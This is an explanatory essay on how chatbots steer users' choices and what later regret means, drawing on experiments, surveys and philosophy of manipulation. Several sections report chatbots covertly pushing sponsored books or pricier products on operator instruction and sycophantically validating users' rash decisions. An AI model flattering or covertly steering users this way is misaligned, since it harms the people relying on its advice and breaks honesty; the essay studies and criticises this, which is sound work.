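# When Chatbots Persuade People Into Choices They May Regret

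## How a chatbot can steer a choice, and what regret means

A chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing and then from further training on which answers are better. People use chatbots to look things up, to write, and to make decisions, such as which laptop to buy, whether a symptom needs a doctor, or what to say to a former partner. An answer can change what someone does, and sometimes that person later wishes they had done something else. People disagree about when such influence is wrong and how much that regret should count.

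Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a novel. The chatbot searches a bookshop's catalogue, finds five titles and recommends among them. The reader cannot see that the bookshop has marked one of the five as sponsored and instructed the chatbot to persuade the reader to choose it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this situation in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, with 2,012 American ebook readers, a catalogue of 5,495 titles and chatbots running on five leading models of the time. For comparison, some readers used an ordinary search page or a chatbot without the instruction. The researchers chose the sponsored titles at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or the reader's taste.

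The bookshop in this story is the operator, meaning the business that deploys a chatbot and gives it standing instructions, which the user may not see. Steering is any influence by the chatbot that makes the user more likely to choose one option, whatever the method or motive. The term is neutral, so it also covers a chatbot that warns a reader against a badly translated edition.

Persuasion is an attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, and it can be honest ("you liked slow-burning mysteries, and this is one"). Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Definitions differ in the details, but falsely claiming that the sponsored novel won a prize would be manipulation under nearly any of them. Praising that novel warmly while saying little about the other four is harder to classify, and much of the debate is about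 cases like this.

A nudge changes how options appear in a way that predictably shifts choices, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. With one group in the experiment, the chatbot used only a nudge. It showed the sponsored book first in a row of covers, each with its ordinary catalogue description. Salvi and his colleagues also use the word more loosely, writing of instructing the models to "nudge" readers when the models were arguing for a book, which is persuasion.

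Dark patterns are designs that lead users to act in the provider's interest and against their own. The term comes from interface design, where common examples are the hidden opt-out and the free trial that quietly becomes a subscription. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply it to conversation, defining an "LLM dark pattern" as a manipulative or deceptive strategy in dialogue, "whether intentional or emergent", that steers users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviours they might not otherwise adopt. The older usage assumed that a designer meant to mislead. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption because it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour was intended or emerged from training by accident.

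Their phrase about what users "might not otherwise adopt" cannot distinguish much by itself, since good advice also leads people to do what they otherwise would not. The distinction depends on their defining property, a predictable shift away from the user's stated or reasonably inferred interests. By that standard the book chatbot is a mild case. All five titles came from a search on the reader's own request, so even a reader who took the sponsored one got something plausible.

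### Two routes to a regretted choice

The bookshop's chatbot steers readers towards a title that someone else picked. Much of the worry about chatbots is instead about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user when that is not warranted. This can happen even when nobody stands to gain from the user's choice. For example, someone might describe a quarrel entirely from their own side and ask whether their partner is manipulating them. The chatbot replies that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, and the user sends an angry message that evening. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives that reply as an example. Its other examples are a chatbot that agrees that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", and one that helps a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

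In another case, a customer with no particular leaning asks a phone company's assistant which plan would suit someone who is nearly always on home wifi. The company has instructed the assistant to favour the unlimited plan, and the assistant finds reasons for it. Here the operator chose the direction, whereas in the quarrel the chatbot made the user more confident in a direction they had already chosen.

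An operator's instruction pushes every user the same way, so it shows up in a count of choices as a surplus of sponsored books or unlimited plans. Sycophancy may leave no surplus, because both partners in a quarrel can consult the same chatbot and each be told they are right. Detecting it requires examining the conversations themselves. Anthropic did this with an automatic classifier on about 38,000 chats in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the chats overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are rough, because another Claude model did the grading and staff checked only a small subset by hand, but the gap between subjects is large. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that it trains the model to be helpful and empathetic.

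Both routes can also operate in the same conversation. Suppose a man who has had a hard year tells a retailer's chatbot that he is tempted by an expensive exercise bike and probably deserves it. The chatbot agrees that the bike would be a great investment in himself and, following the retailer's instructions, recommends the one with the highest margin. Its agreement removes his doubt about buying a bike, and the retailer's instructions determine which one he buys. He might come to regret buying a bike at all, which a franker chatbot would have prevented, or buying that particular model, which a more neutral one would have prevented. Such cases are likely to become more common because AI companies have begun to put advertising into chatbots.

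Shi and colleagues tested whether people notice dark patterns by showing 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Participants readily picked out replies that seemed commercially motivated and agreement that had no basis, but they often took flattery, politeness and wordiness to be the normal way chatbots talk. Most resisted replies they thought were deceptive, though a smaller group accepted or even preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study was small and used scripted scenarios. Someone in the middle of a real quarrel would have no neutral reply for comparison and would probably notice less.

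### What conversation adds to a ranked list

Sellers paid for prominence long before chatbots existed. A search page can put sponsored products at the top, and a banner ad can follow a shopper from site to site. But a results page gives each product about the same space and shows everyone about the same description. Because the paid part is separate from the rest, people can also scroll past it, block it or learn to distrust it. In a chat, the model that answers the question also picks the products and writes what the user reads about them.

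A chatbot can also ask readers what they last enjoyed or whether they want something light. The answers are as useful for selling an unsuitable book as for finding a suitable one. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues coded every description in the conversations where the chatbot had instructions to persuade. When the chatbot could argue freely and without disclosure, the share of descriptions that tied a book to the reader's stated tastes was 65 percentage points higher for sponsored titles than for the rest. For example, a chatbot might describe the same thriller as a study of grief to one reader and as fast-moving to another.

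The effect of such tailoring is less clear. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 people talked with the model GPT-4o for twenty minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Giving the model participants' personal details raised the share who later reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, though nobody had instructed the model to sell anything.

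The chatbot also controls how much it says about each option, which may be its least visible advantage. A results page still shows a neglected book's cover and rating, but a chatbot may mention only its genre. Descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than those of other books. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for unsponsored books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason for interest were 42 points more common. Demonstrably false praise was rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so fact-checking would have caught little. Readers more often chose the sponsored book when the chatbot hedged more about the alternatives or described them in less detail. Superlatives showed no such link, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got them. The researchers did not assign these tactics, so the pattern may partly reflect which readers drew out which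 arguments.

Users can also influence a chatbot. It can give in if a user keeps pushing, whereas arguing with a search page does not change its ranking. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% where the user did not.

The chat format alone made little difference. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, sold them about as well as the search page did. The large shift came when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The same abilities help the user when the aim is good. A librarian also asks questions, adapts to the reader and passes quickly over books that will not suit them.

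### What counts as regret

People regret a choice when they wish, given what they now know or value, that they had chosen differently. Surveys and experiments can easily confuse regret with several similar feelings.

Disappointment is about how a choice turned out. Suppose a woman takes a job after a careful conversation with a chatbot that covered the firm's finances as well as anyone could, and the firm fails within a year because of a fire. She is disappointed, and in one sense she now knows the job was a mistake, but if that were enough for regret, every lost bet would be a regret. A fairer test of regret is whether she would advise a friend in the same position to choose differently, given the facts that could have been found at the time. She would if the firm's debts were public and the chatbot did not mention them.

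People can change their minds about what to choose next without regretting what they chose before. Someone who loved crime novels in January and reads only history by June would not buy the January book again, but does not necessarily wish they had bought something else in January. Changed values can also lead to regret, when a person looks back and rejects both the earlier choice and the taste behind it.

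Anger at being deceived is also distinct from regret about the choice itself. A reader may resent the bookshop's hidden instruction but love the sponsored novel, or regret the novel without minding the instruction. After their experiment, Salvi and colleagues explained to participants what they had done and why. The share who kept their book rather than take a dollar then fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had encountered a persuading chatbot. Some participants may have thought less of the book once they knew why the chatbot had praised it, and others may have been protesting the deception, but a choice between a book and a dollar can't distinguish these motives.

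Regret also depends on what people find out after choosing. A phone customer who never compares plans will never regret the unlimited one, however much it costs. Because regret is the chooser's own judgement, people can be harmed by a choice without regretting it, and they can also regret a sound choice.

### How common it is to ask

American surveys from 2026 disagree about how many people use chatbots. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put the share of adults who ever use them at 49%. In May, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, a survey from Elon University, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week. Differences in samples and wording probably explain much of the gap, since three months of growth can hardly do so. Advice is a common use in both surveys. In Pew's, 20% of all adults used chatbots for medical advice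 and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey, 76% used the models for product research and 43% for major decisions, and 29% said that a model had played a part in a major financial decision. Of the same users, 22% had at some point felt manipulated, which doesn't count anyone who was manipulated without noticing.

Records of conversations give lower numbers, because someone who uses a chatbot for work every day may ask it about a break-up only once. Anthropic classed about 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, over half of them about health or careers. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). In a U.S. panel, 6.9% of ChatGPT conversations showed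 signs that the user wanted to buy something (Southern, 2026, *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*). On a service as large as ChatGPT, even a few per cent of conversations amounts to a great many decisions.

People seem most wary of using AI for shopping. Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier. Only 17% planned to use it to compare prices or deals, and 14% to look for gift ideas. News Radio 1410's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026) cites a YouGov report in which 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday. The results differ less than the headlines suggest, since at most 28% of people in the bank's survey planned to use AI. Both surveys measured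 intentions, and gifts are a special case because many of those who declined to use AI said it takes away the personal side of giving.

There are broadly three views on chatbots steering people's choices. The first is that steering is acceptable if the person would approve of the choice on later reflection. The second is that manipulation wrongs people even when they remain content with what they chose. The third is that chatbot advice mostly informs people, who then decide for themselves. The disagreement is about how much chatbots change what people choose, why chatbots flatter or sell, whether people later approve of their choices, and what that approval proves if the chatbot helped to produce it. The answers also affect which safeguards are worth having.

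## The view that what matters is whether people endorse the choice afterwards

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that governments and employers should arrange choices so that people tend to choose well, while leaving every option open. One worry is that officials would push people towards whatever the officials favoured. Thaler and Sunstein replied that a nudge should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of the book, notes that they took care to make the person nudged the judge of this, rather than the planner.

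For chatbots, this view becomes the endorsement test, under which steering is acceptable if the user later endorses the choice. Suppose a reader finishes the sponsored novel, learns that the bookshop told its chatbot to push it, and is still glad she picked it. By this test, the steering did not wrong her. But if a man quits his job because a chatbot cheered him on, and six months later wishes he had waited, he was wronged.

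Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, limits the standard to choices where only the chooser's welfare is at stake. A message to a former partner also affects the recipient, so the sender's satisfaction is not enough to determine whether the chatbot should have encouraged it.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, also gives approval a modest role. He treats welfare as the goal and people's own judgements as "a good (if imperfect) way" to find out whether a nudge has improved it. A person's approval is therefore evidence, though not proof, that the nudge helped.

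### Clear goals, weak wills and unformed preferences

The test is easiest to apply to people who already know what they want. Sunstein gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and means to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Another example is Edna, a professor who has long meant to join her university's retirement plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically and lets her opt out. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satnav, which chooses the route to a destination the driver has set. He accepts that this is still paternalism, because it assumes the satnav can find a better route than the driver, but says it is paternalism about means, not ends.

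Much chatbot advice helps people get what they wanted before the conversation began. If a phone customer asks for the cheapest plan that covers her usage and the assistant finds it, her endorsement afterwards only confirms that she got what she wanted.

Other people want two things at once. Ted smokes but wishes he could stop. When his government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, so he quits and is glad he did. Joan, a student, drinks more than she would like, and she cuts back when her university tells her that four out of five students drink twice a month or less. Both welcomed the help beforehand as well as afterwards. A chatbot could similarly help a man who asks it to argue with him whenever he wants to buy something after midnight. He may be annoyed with it at one in the morning, but on this view his judgement the next day counts for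 more.

Sugden agrees that the standard works for people like Ted and Joan, but he doubts that many people see themselves as having a self-control problem. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some such issue. This is weak evidence, because Sunstein began the question by telling respondents that many people believe they have one, and most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat".

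The hard cases involve people who have no settled preference until the nudge creates one. Mary's default health insurance plan is cheap, with thin coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked that just as much. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he would lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he would lose by having it. Sunstein expects Thomas to be content either way.

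The bookshop's customer resembles Mary. If the customer would happily have read any of three of the five novels, her approval afterwards cannot show which of the three the chatbot should have recommended, so the standard would allow the bookshop to sell her the one with the best margin. Sunstein concedes that the standard gives no single answer here. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. For Mary, that could mean checking which plan people with her income and health pick when nobody has picked one for them.

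Sunstein thinks the test still rules out some influences. In his example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria. She then eats salad and enjoys that too. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test. Sunstein is not entirely comfortable with this answer, and he quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Supporters and critics of the test mainly disagree about what approval can prove when the influence itself produced it.

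### Why the test is attractive

A chatbot can't avoid influencing people's choices. If it recommends five laptops, it has to list one first, and leaving out a drawback influences the buyer just as mentioning it does. A ban on all influence would therefore ban advice. Supporters of the endorsement test can accept that every answer has some influence and still distinguish good influence from bad by whether people endorse their choices afterwards.

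Judging a choice by whether people endorse it afterwards can also allow for differences between them. A man who buys an expensive exercise bike on a chatbot's encouragement may never use it, while his neighbour, given the same encouragement, rides hers every morning. A rule against praising expensive bikes would protect him but deprive her of encouragement that helped her. Under the endorsement test, the same encouragement can be a mistake in his case and helpful in hers, depending on what each of them later thinks of the purchase.

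People ask chatbots whether to leave a marriage, have a child or give up a secure job. A company can grade this advice by whether users endorse their choices afterwards, without needing an expert theory of the good life or its own view of what makes such decisions good.

The last attraction is practical, since researchers can ask people, and companies can ask their users, whether they stand by a choice. Surveys already show how people feel about nudges in general. Sunstein cites studies in which strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia supported nudges towards healthy living.

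### Why clicks can't replace asking

Designers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees next, have come to a similar idea. These systems usually learn from users' behaviour, on the assumption that people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of crisps at a party to show how that assumption can fail. A guest eats nearly all the crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

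Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive side, which continues to the next item whenever the current one is gripping enough, and a forward-looking side, which weighs whether to stay. Suppose a woman opens a video app. Each video takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. While she is still interested, each video also gives her 2 units of value, so she gains 1. After each video there is an 80% chance that she still wants more, so on average she wants five videos and ends up 5 units better off. If impulse played no part, she would close the app once she lost interest, and a longer visit would indicate a happier user.

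Now each video has a chance *p* of gripping her, so that she watches the next one without deciding to. If *p* is 0.8, she watches four more videos on average after she has had enough. She gets nothing from them, and each one reduces her gain by 1 unit. Her visit grows from five videos to nine, and her gain shrinks from 5 to 1.

In general, let *v* be the average value of an item, *W* the value of the time it takes, and *q* the chance that she still wants more after each one. As long as she visits at all, the expected results are:

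Net gain = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

Length of visit = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the formulas give these figures:

| Chance that a video grips her (*p*) | Videos per visit | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

In the last row, she would watch nine videos too many and end up 4 units worse off. The model assumes that she can foresee this, so she gives up the app. Up to that point, the company would have seen only rising numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how gripping its content is, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no gain. In this example, that happens at ten videos.

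A second app has videos that never grip her but are varied enough that she wants nine of them. She watches nine and gains 9 units. Her visit is nine videos long on both apps, so a company that sees only the length of visits can't tell whether she gained 9 units or 1.

Gripping content is not always bad. If the more gripping videos are also better, so that the average value rises from 2 to 2.4 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, her gain rises from 5 to 6. The effect depends on how pull and value are related in the content available on the platform.

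The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out profit to show that good intentions don't help someone who infers what people want from what they do. Giving the user control isn't enough either. They point out that a browser plug-in re-ranking a feed for its user's benefit would make the same mistake if it had only her past activity to go on.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of another kind of information can show a platform what sort of content it is serving. The most direct way to get it is to ask users. A video app could ask a sample of viewers the next day which videos they were glad to have watched, and rank videos on those answers instead of on viewing time. In the example, this would immediately distinguish the two apps. The timing matters, though, because someone in the middle of a binge may well say that she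 wants another video. Chatbots raise the same difficulty. A user's rating of a reply is a stated opinion rather than a click, but she usually gives it within seconds of reading, before she has acted on any of the reply.

The model depends on the openly stated assumption that the forward-looking side's preferences are the user's real ones. Sunstein assumes much the same when he sides with the Ted who wants to quit smoking against the Ted who wants a cigarette. The assumption is plausible for smoking, but less obviously right for a man who enjoys an evening of silly videos and then reproaches himself out of habit, because his later judgement may be harsher without being wiser.

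### Reflection in developers' published rules

Some AI companies now publish documents on how their models should behave. In Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that acceptable forms of reliance on the model are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it and may be happy to keep relying on Claude, but the case is different if they have said they want to become a better programmer. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, the model can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment".

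The word "would" marks an important difference from Sunstein's standard. Claude has to predict, in the middle of a conversation, what the user would say after thinking it over. Nobody ever has to ask the user afterwards, so a wrong prediction could go unnoticed for a long time.

Endorsement is also only one of Anthropic's tests, and it applies to reliance on the model, not every recommendation it makes. Askell and Carlsmith also forbid Claude to manipulate people, which they define as influencing them through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They make no exception for users who would be pleased with the result. Their account of deception is closer to the endorsement test, because it depends on whether people would consent to a false belief "if they understood what was happening". Anthropic released the document in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported then that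 the company expected it to change.

OpenAI puts more weight on the decision the user makes. Announcing a new version of its rules in February 2025, it wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and should avoid "steering users with an agenda". The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed the model to push back against a request that ran counter to the user's best interests, while remaining "respectful of the user's final decisions". In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The approved answer is that the free plan may well be enough, and the forbidden one is an enthusiastic pitch for the paid plan. OpenAI has since revised the rules twice, most recently in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

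OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Keeping that commitment requires someone to tell time well spent from time wasted, which the length of a visit does not reveal. The company also doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Supporters of the endorsement test let users judge their own choices for the same reason.

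The two emphases can lead to different advice. With the man who has had a hard year and wants the expensive bike, a model that defers to his decision might raise one doubt and then help him order, while a model that tries to predict what he will think in the spring might ask whether he still uses the last exercise equipment he bought. Both companies present these documents as aims and acknowledge that their models sometimes fall short, as Anthropic's own count of sycophantic replies shows.

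### When to ask, what people must know and what counts as approval

Anyone applying the test has to decide when to ask people whether they endorse the choice. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked making phone calls while driving until a set of vivid warnings put him off. He would have rejected the warnings beforehand, but now he can't imagine why anyone would make calls while driving. Sunstein leaves open whether Jonathan's earlier or later view should count, and again suggests looking at his welfare directly.

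It also matters when people are asked whether they endorse a choice. At the end of a chat, a user may still feel flattered. After a year, the user's answer reflects luck and changed tastes as well as the quality of the advice. A sensible delay probably depends on the decision. A reader can judge a novel when she has finished it, and a customer can judge a phone plan after a few bills, but someone who has changed careers may need a year or more. A patient's view of an operation comes too late to help that patient, though it may help the next one.

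The person's knowledge matters as much as the timing, since a phone customer who never compares plans can't regret the unlimited one. A fair test would presumably require telling her what the alternatives cost and that the company had instructed its assistant to favour this one. Sunstein asks whether to go further and consider what people would think if they had all the relevant information and no biases. Approval under those conditions would be more trustworthy, but no survey can measure it. Someone has to work out what the fully informed, unbiased customer would say, and that person's own opinions can easily influence the answer.

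This is close to Sugden's complaint. He calls the appeal to such hidden preferences "straightforwardly paternalistic". In his reply to Sunstein, he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard, and that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. Sunstein answers that he and Thaler never denied being paternalists, and that the standard is meant to constrain their paternalism. This answer works better for Luke and his pills than for the customer, because Luke can say for himself what he wants.

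We still have to decide what counts as endorsement. Sticking with a choice is poor evidence of it. In Sunstein's example, George gets electricity from coal until his government moves everyone to slightly more expensive wind power unless they opt out, and he doesn't bother to opt out. His inaction alone could mean approval or mere laziness. But George also says that he approves of the policy and of his own enrolment, which are two separate judgements. Sunstein acknowledges that people may approve of nudges in general and feel differently about being nudged themselves. The reader who loves the sponsored novel but resents the hidden instruction is similarly divided.

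Being glad is also a weak test, because a reader can enjoy the sponsored novel even if she would have enjoyed another of the five far more. A stricter test is whether she would pick it again over the other four, given what she now knows about the books and the bookshop. To answer that properly, she would have to read at least some of the others. A researcher might pay a few hundred people to do that, but a bookshop is unlikely to arrange it for every sale.

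## The view that manipulation is wrong even when people stay content

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that people can be manipulated into choices they are glad they made. They use the case of a woman who loves martinis but worries about her weight, and who agrees that she shouldn't drink tonight. Her friends know this and, without telling her why, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles, doesn't drink, and is glad the next morning. Her friends did nothing wrong by the endorsement test, but on this view they still manipulated her. If she found out, she would realise that other people's plans had shaped a decision she thought was her own.

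On this view, how a choice came about matters in itself, whatever the chooser thinks of it later. Susser and colleagues explain this through autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices for reasons they can endorse. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better, because he wants it to reflect his own taste. He feels this more strongly about his career and how to live. If a chatbot secretly made such choices for him, he would lose the chance to make them himself, even if it chose well.

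Few philosophers conclude that manipulation is always wrong on balance. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), describes a common position that there is always some moral reason against manipulation, but that stronger reasons can outweigh it. If Irving manipulates his friend Tonya into not going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave, he may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. Noggle adds that hardly anyone defends the opposite extreme, that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person manipulated.

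Even Sunstein, who did most to develop the endorsement test, accepts part of this view. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls a statement manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He objects that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and that it may lead them to choices that serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. The dispute is over how much the lack of respect counts when people's choices still serve their own welfare.

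### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and a sales conversation can show how their views differ. Suppose the man who wanted an exercise bike after a hard year is choosing between one for $500 and one for $1,500. The retailer earns more from the $1,500 bike and has secretly told its chatbot to push it. The chatbot tells him that after such a year he deserves the best. It describes the more expensive bike's screen and classes at length and gives the cheaper bike one line. Everything it says about the bikes is true. He buys the more expensive one and is pleased with it.

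Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who persuades openly gives reasons or incentives, and someone who coerces leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the other person knows they are being influenced. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, usually by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, such as biases or passing moods. Manipulation should worry us more the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses, but influence only has to be deliberately hidden to count as manipulation.

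An influence can count as open even if people don't know every detail of it. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a packet roughly understands that health officials want to put him off smoking. If he learned that the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to drive smokers towards drink, he would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, the bike buyer expects a shop to want to sell him a bike, but he may not expect it to recommend bikes based on their profit margins.

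In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. He compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, because she will give in more easily if she is anxious. The danger to her job is real but irrelevant to the holidays. The man's hard year is also real but irrelevant to which bike is better, so the sales talk is manipulative on Noggle's account too.

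Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have for doing it. The retailer presumably would have used the same sales talk even if it had revealed no reason to buy the bike, since it wanted whatever would sell the bike. Klenk accepts that very many sales count as manipulative on his account. He doesn't treat manipulation as bad by definition, and suspects that parents of young children often manipulate them permissibly. Someone who adopts his definition therefore needs a further argument to show that the retailer wronged its customer.

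All three accounts class the original conversation as manipulation. They diverge when its details change.

| Change to the conversation | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot first explains that the retailer wants to sell the dearer bike because it earns more, then flatters him as before | No, the influence is open | Yes, the hard year still distorts his choice | Yes, the retailer still doesn't care whether he sees good reasons |
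| The instruction stays hidden, but the chatbot gives only true and relevant reasons, such as his bad knee | Yes, the motive is hidden | Probably not, unless the profit margin was itself relevant | Depends on why the chatbot gave those reasons |
| The retailer gives no instruction, and the chatbot flatters him because of its training | Probably not, nobody meant to hide an influence | Probably not, nobody tried to mislead him | Yes, if the developer didn't care whether the flattery showed him good reasons |

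The first change is a problem for Susser and colleagues, who hold that friends who openly put martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink are tempting her, not manipulating her. If she can't resist, they have coerced her. If she could have resisted but drinks anyway, she has acted on a bad reason. Klenk answers with cases of open manipulation. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels, even if she can see what he is doing. Most people would call this manipulation, and calling it coercion seems too strong. If openness were enough to rule out manipulation, the retailer could post a notice about its profits and then flatter its customers as much as it liked without manipulating them.

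With the second change, Klenk's verdict depends on what the chatbot would have done if flattery had been more likely to sell the bike. If it would have flattered the man instead, it mentioned his knee only to make the sale, and it manipulated him even though it happened to give him a good reason. If it mentioned his knee because that showed him a real advantage of the bike, it did not manipulate him. A buyer could not tell the two cases apart by reading the conversations.

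The third change matters most for sycophancy, where there may be no manipulator with a plan. In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle suggests that we could drop the requirement of intent, deny that such machines manipulate, or say that they do so only in a looser sense. We could also blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Klenk's account fits well with blaming designers. Noggle's 1996 account fits less easily because it concerns attempts to lead people astray, and it is unclear whether a flattering chatbot attempts this.

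### Process harm and outcome harm

Developers need a way to test chatbots for manipulation before philosophers agree on what it is. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) therefore define manipulation by a model's output. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, want or do by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This definition is close to Noggle's but doesn't require anyone to intend the effect, so flattery that emerged from training can count as manipulation.

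El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, then separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm, while rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, involves none. Either can lead to outcome harm. For example, someone might develop an eating disorder after a chatbot gives them good reasons to eat more healthily. The contented bike buyer has suffered process harm without any obvious outcome harm.

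A single conversation can mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames a client about his body. They also regard even an accurate argument as manipulation disguised as reasoning if a chatbot makes it in technical language that the user can't follow.

One reason to examine the process is that outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, and people disagree about which outcomes are bad. Two friends might argue about whether a third was right to quit her job but quickly agree that a chatbot shouldn't have invented a deadline to hurry her. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

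El-Sayed and colleagues also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because people choose less well when someone exploits their biases. But in experiments with 10,101 people, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether a model changed beliefs or behaviour. This suggests that developers cannot reliably predict a model's effects by counting manipulative phrases before release.

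An evaluator therefore has reason to measure both the process of persuasion and its outcomes. A chatbot whose lies happened not to work on the test participants would pass if only outcomes were measured, and measuring only the process would mean approving one that made an honest, well-reasoned case for a diet to a person for whom it was dangerous.

### Nudges and the claim that influence is unavoidable

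Before chatbots became common, philosophers were already debating the methods used to influence people, because critics charged that nudges bypass reason. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. The two figures mean the same thing, so a surgeon who picks the first wording to win consent is relying on a quirk in how people think.

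"Bypassing reason" is hard to define exactly. If it means preventing any thought at all, it covers little beyond the popular idea of subliminal advertising. If it means any influence other than argument, it also covers dressing up for a job interview.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks whether people can detect a nudge. He thinks a watchful person should be able to spot each particular nudge, even if the government has already announced that it uses nudges in general. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level arguably passes this test, because anyone who wonders about the layout can look at it.

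De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people can resist a nudge even when it isn't transparent. A customer steered toward the salad by the layout may ignore it because he wants a burger, without noticing the layout. If they are right, the demand that nudges be detectable needs a basis other than people's ability to resist them, such as people's interest in knowing who is trying to shape their choices.

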